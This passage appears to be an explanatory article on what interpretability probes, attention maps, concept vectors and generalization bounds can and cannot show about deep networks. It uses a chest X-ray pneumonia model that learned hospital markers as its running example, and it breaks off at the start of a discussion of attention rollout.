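# Probes, attention maps, concept vectors and generalization bounds: what each can show about a deep network

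## Which questions each method answers

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as the probability of a disease, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for one input, and its activations, taken as an encoding of the inputs, are its representation. A training algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on those examples. A trained network may have millions or billions of weights, and someone could read all of them and still not know why the network scored one X-ray high and another low.

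Researchers can learn more about a deep network in two broad ways. They can look inside it and describe what they find, using tools such as probes, attention maps and concept activation vectors. Or they can use learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, to prove an upper limit on how often the network will err. These approaches answer different questions, and an assessor who mistakes an answer to one question for an answer to another can badly misjudge a network.

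### A network that could read the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For one of these networks, they pooled images from two US institutions, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They trained the network on images from 70 percent of the patients, used another 10 percent to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and kept the last 20 percent as held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training.

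Held-out data matter because a network with almost seven million weights can fit quirks of its training images in addition to signs of the disease. The generalization gap is the error on new data from the same source minus the error on the training data. A network that misclassifies 2 percent of its training images and 10 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 8 percentage points.

Zech and colleagues scored their networks by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pooled network reached 0.931 on held-out images from its two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, a hospital network in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Both scores come from images not used in training, so a large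 generalization gap cannot explain the drop. The cause was a distribution shift, meaning that the training data came from a different source than the data the network was later used on.

Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2 percent carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH images. A network that could identify the hospital could therefore predict the label fairly well without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH test images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The token has no real connection to pneumonia, but it is correlated with the label in the training data, which makes it a spurious signal.

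Such a signal can predict pneumonia well on its own. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. At the rates above, about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20 percent of the other images. A random case therefore outranks a random non-case about 73 percent of the time and ties with it about 25 percent of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or roughly 0.86.

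On an average NIH image, 36 of 49 subregions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty, so painting over the token would not have solved the problem. Below, "hospital tag" means all of these marks together.

### Four questions about one network

Someone who has to judge the pneumonia network might want to know four things:

- Is a property, here the hospital, present in the activations?
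- Does the network use it when it scores an image?
- Where will the network fail, meaning on which patients or at which sites?
- How often will it err on new data from the same source?

A network may encode information that it does not use. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, noted that a model may encode a patient's race or sex, and that it was unclear how to establish whether the model used that information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, have since measured the difference. They took the final-layer activations of six pretrained networks, subtracted the part that a linear regression could predict from a patient attribute, and trained a new classifier for chest findings on what remained. A simple classifier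 could identify a patient's sex from the original activations with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to identify, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC for the findings by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes they tried.

Those numbers cover only linear use. After the subtraction, a more flexible classifier could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97. The drop also measures what a newly trained classifier loses, which shows a statistical dependence but does not prove that a model causally relies on the attribute.

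Zech and colleagues tested whether networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia by changing the training data. They built pools of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 percent and NIH 0.1 percent, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia in training, the more the networks relied on it. This is stronger evidence of use than any reading of activations, but it requires retraining the network, which an outside assessor can seldom do.

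Knowing that a network uses the tag narrows down where it will fail, but failure also depends largely on how the tag and the disease are associated at the new site. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* shows this dependence in a different kind of medical imaging. A disease classifier whose training data linked the imaging device to the patient's health did well on test data that kept or strengthened the link, but its AUROC dropped sharply where the link differed. A classifier trained on unlinked data stayed steady. Other tests show only that something is wrong. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, masked the clinically relevant part of chest X-rays and found that classifiers trained on one large dataset still beat chance. That is good reason to distrust a classifier, but it doesn't show a doctor which patients the classifier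 will get wrong.

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar doesn't show whether the network will get it wrong. *FailSAE* (2026), a paper on predicting the failures of models that handle images and text, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failures as separate tasks, because a network may well be right about an input from a new source and also makes mistakes on inputs from the old one.

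The error rate on new data from the same source is an average, so it doesn't show which cases the network gets wrong. If a network errs on 5 percent of 10,000 X-rays, the 500 mistakes may be scattered at random, or they may include every patient on one small ward. The hospital tag adds to the problem, because reading it improves the scores as long as images keep arriving from NIH and Mount Sinai in the same proportions. A guarantee about performance on that mixture could therefore be correct even if patients in Indiana got poor readings.

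A probe tests whether information about a chosen property is present in a network's activations. It is a small classifier trained to predict that property from the activations while the network is frozen. An attention map bears only loosely on whether the network uses the information. It displays the attention weights in a transformer, the design behind most language models. These weights are the shares that one position gives to others when it mixes information from them, so the map shows where information could have come from. A TCAV score addresses use more directly. It relies on a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that separates examples of a named concept from other examples, and gives the fraction of a class's inputs whose class score rises when the activation moves along that direction. A generalization bound addresses the error rate by giving a proved upper limit on error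 over new data from the same source, which holds with a stated probability.

None of the four methods alone can show where the network will fail. Even the evidence about whether the network uses a concept is weaker than it may look. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for studying the internals of networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and they class CAVs with the methods that generally give no causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. According to the survey, probes identify what someone can decode, and they support causal claims only once a researcher intervenes on the directions the probes find and watches the output.

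### Describing a network and predicting its failures

An accurate description of a network may not help anyone predict its mistakes. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt argued that research on network internals relied too much on intuition. They named five obstacles: too few falsifiable hypotheses, the seductive appeal of visualizations, methods built on unverified principles, too little quantification, and too few tests with the people the explanations are meant to help.

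Morcos and Leavitt discuss two case studies, saliency maps and single neurons. Saliency maps are heatmaps of the input regions that matter most to an output. If such a map explains a decision, a person who sees it should get better at predicting what the network will do next. They cite one experiment in which maps gave people no such advantage and another in which the advantage was weak. The second case study is a well-known neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers switched it off, the network's ability to label sentiment barely changed, which showed that the network hardly depended on the neuron for this task even though the neuron did track sentiment.

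"Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research" recommends stating claims that could turn out false, and ranks examples from very weak to strong. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is very weak because no observation would refute it. The claim that such neurons exist is testable but not very informative. The claim that removing them lowers test accuracy is better. The strong version specifies how much accuracy should fall, on which inputs, and what should happen if the network instead relies on directions spread across many neurons.

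Claims about the hospital tag can also be ranked from weak to strong. "The network looks at the corner" is weak because it predicts almost nothing. A stronger claim would be that covering the tag changes the pneumonia score more than covering a patch of equal size elsewhere, and that moving a Mount Sinai tag onto an NIH image raises the score. Researchers can check this by deliberately adding tags to images.

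Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, turn this demand into three criteria, each tied to a use. An interpretation should be falsifiable, so that someone who uses it to repair a known fault can find out whether it was wrong. It should be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across runs and under small changes, so that people can use it to detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. It should also be predictive, so that people can use it to anticipate problems no one has seen yet. Here a prediction is a scientific one, made in advance and counted against the theory if it fails, rather than any output of a network, as the word is used in machine learning.

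Their main example concerns a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as *el doctor*, the masculine form. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron controls the masculine word. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men. Both readings fit all the data, but only the first would imply a bias about professions. Telling them apart requires other inputs, such as female doctors or men who are not doctors. A direction in the pneumonia network that separates the two hospitals is ambiguous in the same way, since it also partly separates the sick from the well. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how networks train, calls for the same kind of test. It argues that an interpretation that has found a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that keep the mechanism and break the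 competing shortcuts.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, not including CAVs, and none meets all three criteria. Attention fails all three, while probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the pass for probing deserves some caution because a reproducible result can still be misleading. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that a method for inferring properties from a language model's features scored high even when the features were random.

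Researchers can measure whether looking inside a model improves predictions of its behavior. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, each to answer yes or no by a hidden rule over ten named fields. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and then had to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. When the model gave no explanation of its own, or a false one, methods based on gradients (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly) raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known tools, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. This is probably because the gradients tracked which fields drove the decision, while the other readouts mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input. The gain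 from gradients is modest, given that the rules were simple and the task was to predict ordinary decisions, not failures at a new site.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out edge cases, which is often where the risks arise. The hospital tag is a partial counterexample. The explanation that the network uses the tag to identify the hospital is short, and it gives good reason to expect worse performance in Indiana. But it doesn't show which Indiana patients the network will misclassify, and on that point their objection seems right.

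### What "theoretical" means here

A probe's accuracy, an attention map and a TCAV score are measurements on one trained network with one set of inputs. A theoretical result follows from assumptions about learning and holds wherever those assumptions do. For a generalization bound, the usual assumption is that the training examples and the new examples are independent draws from a single distribution. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states a recent bound in the standard form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the network's error on that distribution is no higher than a number computed from data. If δ is 0.05, at most one draw in twenty would produce a number that is too low. The 95 percent applies to the draw of the sample, not to the prediction for any single patient. A bound from the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data does not cover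 the Indiana data, which come from a different distribution.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recall that classical learning theory gave clean guarantees for simple models, but that deep networks generalize better than those approaches can guarantee or explain. They favour theory that aims to predict typical behaviour accurately instead of setting rigorous limits on the worst case. Experiments can refute such predictions, and an assessor can't use them as guarantees.

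The proof of a generalization bound gives an inequality, but calculating the bound for a particular network still requires measured quantities, such as its error on the training data. The result can be too high to be useful, in which case the bound is called vacuous. For example, a bound of 60 percent error on a yes-or-no diagnosis is still mathematically valid, but it is vacuous because a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

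## Training a probe and reading its accuracy

An assessor can train a probe on the pneumonia network's activations to find out whether they encode which hospital an image came from. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study the role of each layer. Fitting a probe is quick and takes little compute, but its accuracy is hard to interpret because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network.

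### Fitting the probe

The assessor first chooses a property, a layer, a set of labelled examples and a type of classifier. Labels for the hospital are easy to get, because every image comes from a known source. Labels for part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) usually require human annotators. Either way, the examples must isolate the property. If most of the Mount Sinai images showed bedridden patients, a probe might detect posture instead of the hospital. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data among the field's unsolved problems.

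The assessor then runs each example through the frozen network and records the activation h at the chosen layer. Training changes only the probe. A logistic probe computes

P(Mount Sinai | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. If h is (1.0, 0.3), w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5, the score w·h + b is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the probability is 0.77. For a property with more than two values, the probe computes one score per value and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

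This probe is linear because the boundary between its two classes is flat. A multilayer probe adds hidden layers and can have a curved boundary. Other kinds include the nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the label of the closest labelled activation. Some researchers use it in proofs.

A probe's accuracy on held-out examples means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, a transformer language model. Their probe for named entities (such as people and places) was right 93.5 percent of the time, and their probe for the start of a phrase was right 85.1 percent of the time. But most words are not part of a name, so guessing the most common label scores 86.1 percent on named entities, compared with 59.3 percent on phrase starts. The phrase-start probe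 therefore beat its baseline by about 26 points, and the named-entity probe beat its own by about 7.

Another baseline is the same network with random weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an older language model, for part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained layer that received the same word vectors. The probe could therefore reach almost the same accuracy without anything the layer had learned.

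Corrupting the labels can also show that a test is weak. *LLMs Explain't* describes a method that predicts human-listed features of words, such as their categories, from a language model's word vectors. Replacing the correct categories with random ones lowered the score on one dataset only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the original score is weak evidence that the vectors encode the categories.

Comparisons between layers also need care. Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate linearly with each deeper layer. They explain this as an indirect consequence of training, which forces the last layer to separate the classes linearly. Probe accuracy on the labels a network was trained on should therefore rise with depth.

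### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself. If the activations preserve the identity of each word, the probe can map each word to the tag it usually had in training, even if the layer encodes nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks to measure this. They took every distinct word in the vocabulary and drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags for it at random, at roughly the rates of the real tags. Every occurrence of the word then kept that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, it was a preposition everywhere. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang trained the same type of probe on the real and the random tags and defined

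selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They obtained these figures, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random tags. Its advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorize. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on real tags and removed much of that capacity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

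Selectivity is easy to misinterpret. The linear probe's control score of 71.2 shows how much this kind of probe could memorize from these activations, and therefore how much of its accuracy on the real task could come from memorization. It does not show that the probe memorized 71.2 points' worth of the real tags.

The most selective probe is not always the right choice. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) scored 89.0 percent, with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on that task and 93.0 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang took the higher accuracy of multilayer probes as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

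Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech was 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first layer and only 0.3 points more than on the untrained one. But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network has computed from context.

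A control task is useful only if it lets a probe use the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Compared with the shuffled control, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

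In chest X-ray data, a patient with several images might be the counterpart of a repeated word. If the same patients appear in the training and test sets, a probe can identify the patient and output the label it learned for that patient. Training a probe on random labels, one per patient, would reveal this. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set, as Zech and colleagues did for their networks, would prevent it.

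Control tasks also assume that a probe's score on random labels comes from the probe alone, which may be false. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags. This gave it the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

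In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) offer a different correction. They measure, in bits, the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a label with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the message must also convey the probe.

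The online code accounts for this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any model. She and the receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain. For example, suppose Alice is sending labels for 1,000 images from two hospitals. The first 100 labels take one bit each, or 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the relation is harder to learn, the probe might give the next 400 labels a probability of only 0.6 and reach 0.9 for the last 500. The labels would then need 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the message for the harder relation is about twice as long.

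The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Its length is

KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activation)]

where α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures how far training had to move the weights. The second term is the cost of the labels, averaged over β. The online code is easier to use, because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data.

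Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, accuracy was misleadingly higher for random tags (96.3 percent) than for real ones (93.7 percent). Codelengths were shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267 with the variational code and 173 against 302 with the online code. On the first layer above the word vectors, the variational codelengths were 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones. Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed also reversed the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers but left the codelength ranking unchanged.

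The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe during training. Probes for real tags kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, and those for random tags kept 137 to 481. Training with this method therefore produces a small probe that works well, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for by hand.

Codelength can mislead, because the result can depend on how it is calculated. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's trained second layer than for a randomly initialized one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65). An assessor who relies on a small difference in codelength should calculate it both ways.

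### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the search for a suitably simple probe is misguided. If probing asks how much information the activations R contain about a property T, then the natural measure is the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the property, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activation. No one can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss in bits is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. For English part of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore contain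 at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, or 94 percent of H(T). On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned it.

The argument limits what any probe can show. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on an input can add information about a property of that input. BERT's activations are a function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much. The theorem also applies to images. The information about the hospital is already in the pixels, so an ideal probe that found it in the activations would show only that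 the network had kept it.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the reply that a network can make information easier to extract. For example, if two pixels are independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is 1 when they differ, the pixels determine the label completely, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But the best logistic probe on the two pixels gives every case a probability of 0.5 and extracts none of that information. If a layer computes the absolute difference between the pixels, a logistic probe on that layer predicts the label perfectly, even though the layer has added no information and has discarded the pixels' individual values.

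Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about part of speech as these vectors, because the activations determine the word. Yet in six of eleven languages, their estimate of this information was no higher for BERT than for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set, which means that even the strongest probes they could train missed some of the information in BERT's activations.

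The reply seems right for most questions about a network. Each later layer only multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple function, so it may be able to make little use of information that only an elaborate probe can recover. Complex mappings can also mislead. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to whatever causal model a researcher has in mind. But Pimentel and colleagues are right when the question is whether information can be recovered at all. A hospital that wants to know whether anyone could recover a patient's sex from stored activations should use the strongest probe it can train, since an attacker would not stick to linear ones.

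### From present to used

None of these corrections shows whether the network uses the property. Elazar and colleagues tested this with amnesic probing, which removes the property from BERT's activations and measures how well BERT then predicts words. Kim and colleagues subtracted patient attributes from activations, but they trained a new classifier on what was left. Amnesic probing keeps the network's own output layer, so it tests the existing network.

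The removal starts from a linear probe. If the probe's weights are w, then

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

takes out the part of the activation h that lies along w. For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h′ is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's score w·h′ is now zero. Other directions may still give the property away, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the result, removed its directions as well, and repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than about the majority baseline.

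Any damage to the activations might hurt word prediction, whatever information is lost, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the network back the correct value of the property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy returned, the loss of the property could explain the drop.

BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly before any removal. Accuracy was this high because the input included the word itself. All figures below are percentages, except the number of directions.

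| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
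| Phrase end | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can detect phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the baseline, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is a small sample.

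The result for phrase boundaries applies to the last layer, with the word visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and removing them from some middle layers had a larger effect. Removing part of speech with the word hidden lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. In some sentences the network then replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

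The figures for dependency labels are much weaker evidence. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the six cases. With the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for both dependency labels and fine part of speech, so the method could not show that BERT used either property.

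They then tried two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For dependency labels, mean projection removed 41 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 percent, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0. LEACE lowered it to 86.8. BERT does seem to use dependency information, but the loss is 7 to 15 points, far below the 87 in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

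Even when removal is precise, all these methods remove only linear information, and a later layer may be able to recover the rest. Removal may also have no effect even if the network uses the property, because the network may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same output. Removal can also affect other properties correlated with the target. In the pneumonia network, a direction that separates the hospitals also partly separates the sick from the well, so removing it could change the pneumonia score even if the network ignored the hospital. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions would not reveal this mistake.

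Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test called activation patching. A researcher copies the part of one input's activation that lies along the probe's directions into another input's activation. In the hospital example, the researcher would copy that part from a Mount Sinai image's activation into an NIH image's activation and check whether the pneumonia score rises. Removal tests whether the network needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to change the output. Patching does not fix the problem of correlated properties, because the copied part may still contain signs of disease.

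### How much weight a probe's accuracy can bear

In recent work, researchers largely agree that a probe's accuracy is evidence only that information is present in the network. Sharkey and colleagues state that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, though they have a stake in it because they propose networks trained to be interpretable from the start.

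Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for showing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing for sensitive attributes and suggesting hypotheses for causal tests. They advise against judging whether a model is safe from a probe alone, and against treating low accuracy as proof that a property is absent, since a different probe might find it. Probes can also be valuable for detection, such as flagging deception or likely errors, even if no one knows what role the information plays in the network.

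Their survey also sets out standards for probing studies. Combined with the experiments above, these suggest that a probe report should contain at least:

- the property, the source of its labels, the layer, and how the examples were split, including whether any patient or word appears on both sides;
- the type and size of the probe, with a reason for using anything more complex than a linear one;
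- held-out accuracy next to the majority baseline, the score on an untrained network, and either a control task that fits the data or a codelength;
- results for several layers, random seeds and data splits;
- for any claim that the network uses the property, an intervention on the activations, with the effect of an equally large random change for comparison.

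## Reading an attention map

Attention weights are part of the computation that produces a transformer's output, so an attention map may seem to show that the network uses a piece of information, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. The transformer calculates these weights for every input, so an assessor can get a map without labels or extra training, but it is much harder to know what a large weight means.

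### From the formula to the map

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and small patches in an image. It keeps one vector for each position and updates it layer by layer. Positions exchange information only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head turns the vector at position i into a query q_i and the vector at each position j into a key k_j. The attention weight from i to j is

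α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over every position m that i can draw on. The weights are positive and add up to one. If three positions have scores (q·k / √d) of 2, 0.75 and 0.05, their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The head's output for position i is then

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where x_j is the vector at position j, and f(x_j) is its value vector, which the head gets by multiplying x_j by two more learned matrices.

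An attention map for one head is a grid with a row for each position i and a column for each position j. A darker cell means a larger α_ij. A ten-word sentence gives 100 cells, and the values in each row add up to one. In language models that generate text, a position cannot draw on later ones, so nearly half of the grid is blank.

The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so each sentence produces 144 maps. People often average the heads in a layer or show only the last layer. Averaging can hide a head that matters. If one head gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.01, the average is about 0.08. Showing a single head can also mislead, because one of 144 maps may look sensible by chance. An assessor who receives one map should ask how its author chose it.

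### Large weights on short vectors

A weight says what share of a value vector the head adds, but value vectors differ in length. Suppose the three positions above have value vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 1:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A looks like by far the most important position on the map, but it adds the least. It contributes 12 percent of the total length of 0.57, while B contributes 70 percent.

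In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed drawing maps from the length of α_ij f(x_j) instead of from α_ij alone. They compared the two kinds of map in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a typical head, the lengths of the value vectors had a standard deviation of 22 percent of their mean, so the two maps are fairly similar for many words. The maps differ sharply for the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. Separators get very large weights but have short value vectors, and the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

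This supports an earlier hypothesis about why BERT gives separators so much weight. The weights in a row must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere. Putting it on a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. The hypothesis also fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

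Generative language models have a similar pattern called an attention sink, in which the first few tokens receive a large share of the weight whatever they mean. This can easily distort measurements of attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports how attention falls with distance in several language models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention was 87 percent lower at a distance of 95 tokens than at a distance of 5. At exactly 100 tokens it jumped to 3.7 times the level at 5, because the position being measured could be the start of the text. Someone looking only at the map might have concluded that the text 100 tokens back was important, so Dangal and Shakya excluded that distance from their analysis.

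This kind of map, called a norm-weighted map, better describes what one head adds and takes little extra work to draw. It still doesn't show direction. If B's and C's contributions point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has a length of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The map also doesn't show what later layers do with the result.

### Following attention through the layers

Another problem with a map of a late layer is that its columns are labeled with input words, but the vectors at those positions have already absorbed information from other words. *LLMs Explain't*, a post-mortem from January 2026, reports that by the middle layers, the vector at a position had become much less similar to the word vector it started from. It also reports that the maps still appeared to show linguistic relations after the word vectors were shuffled, positions were swapped and noise was added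 to the attention scores. The paper gives no figures for either finding, so it does not show how large the problem is. But the perturbation test is easy to repeat, and a map that looks equally convincing after shuffling cannot be evidence of a relation between particular words.

Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, started from the fact that each layer adds the output of attention to the vector that was already there. They represent this by mixing the attention matrix W of each layer, averaged over heads, with the identity matrix I, and then multiplying the layers together:

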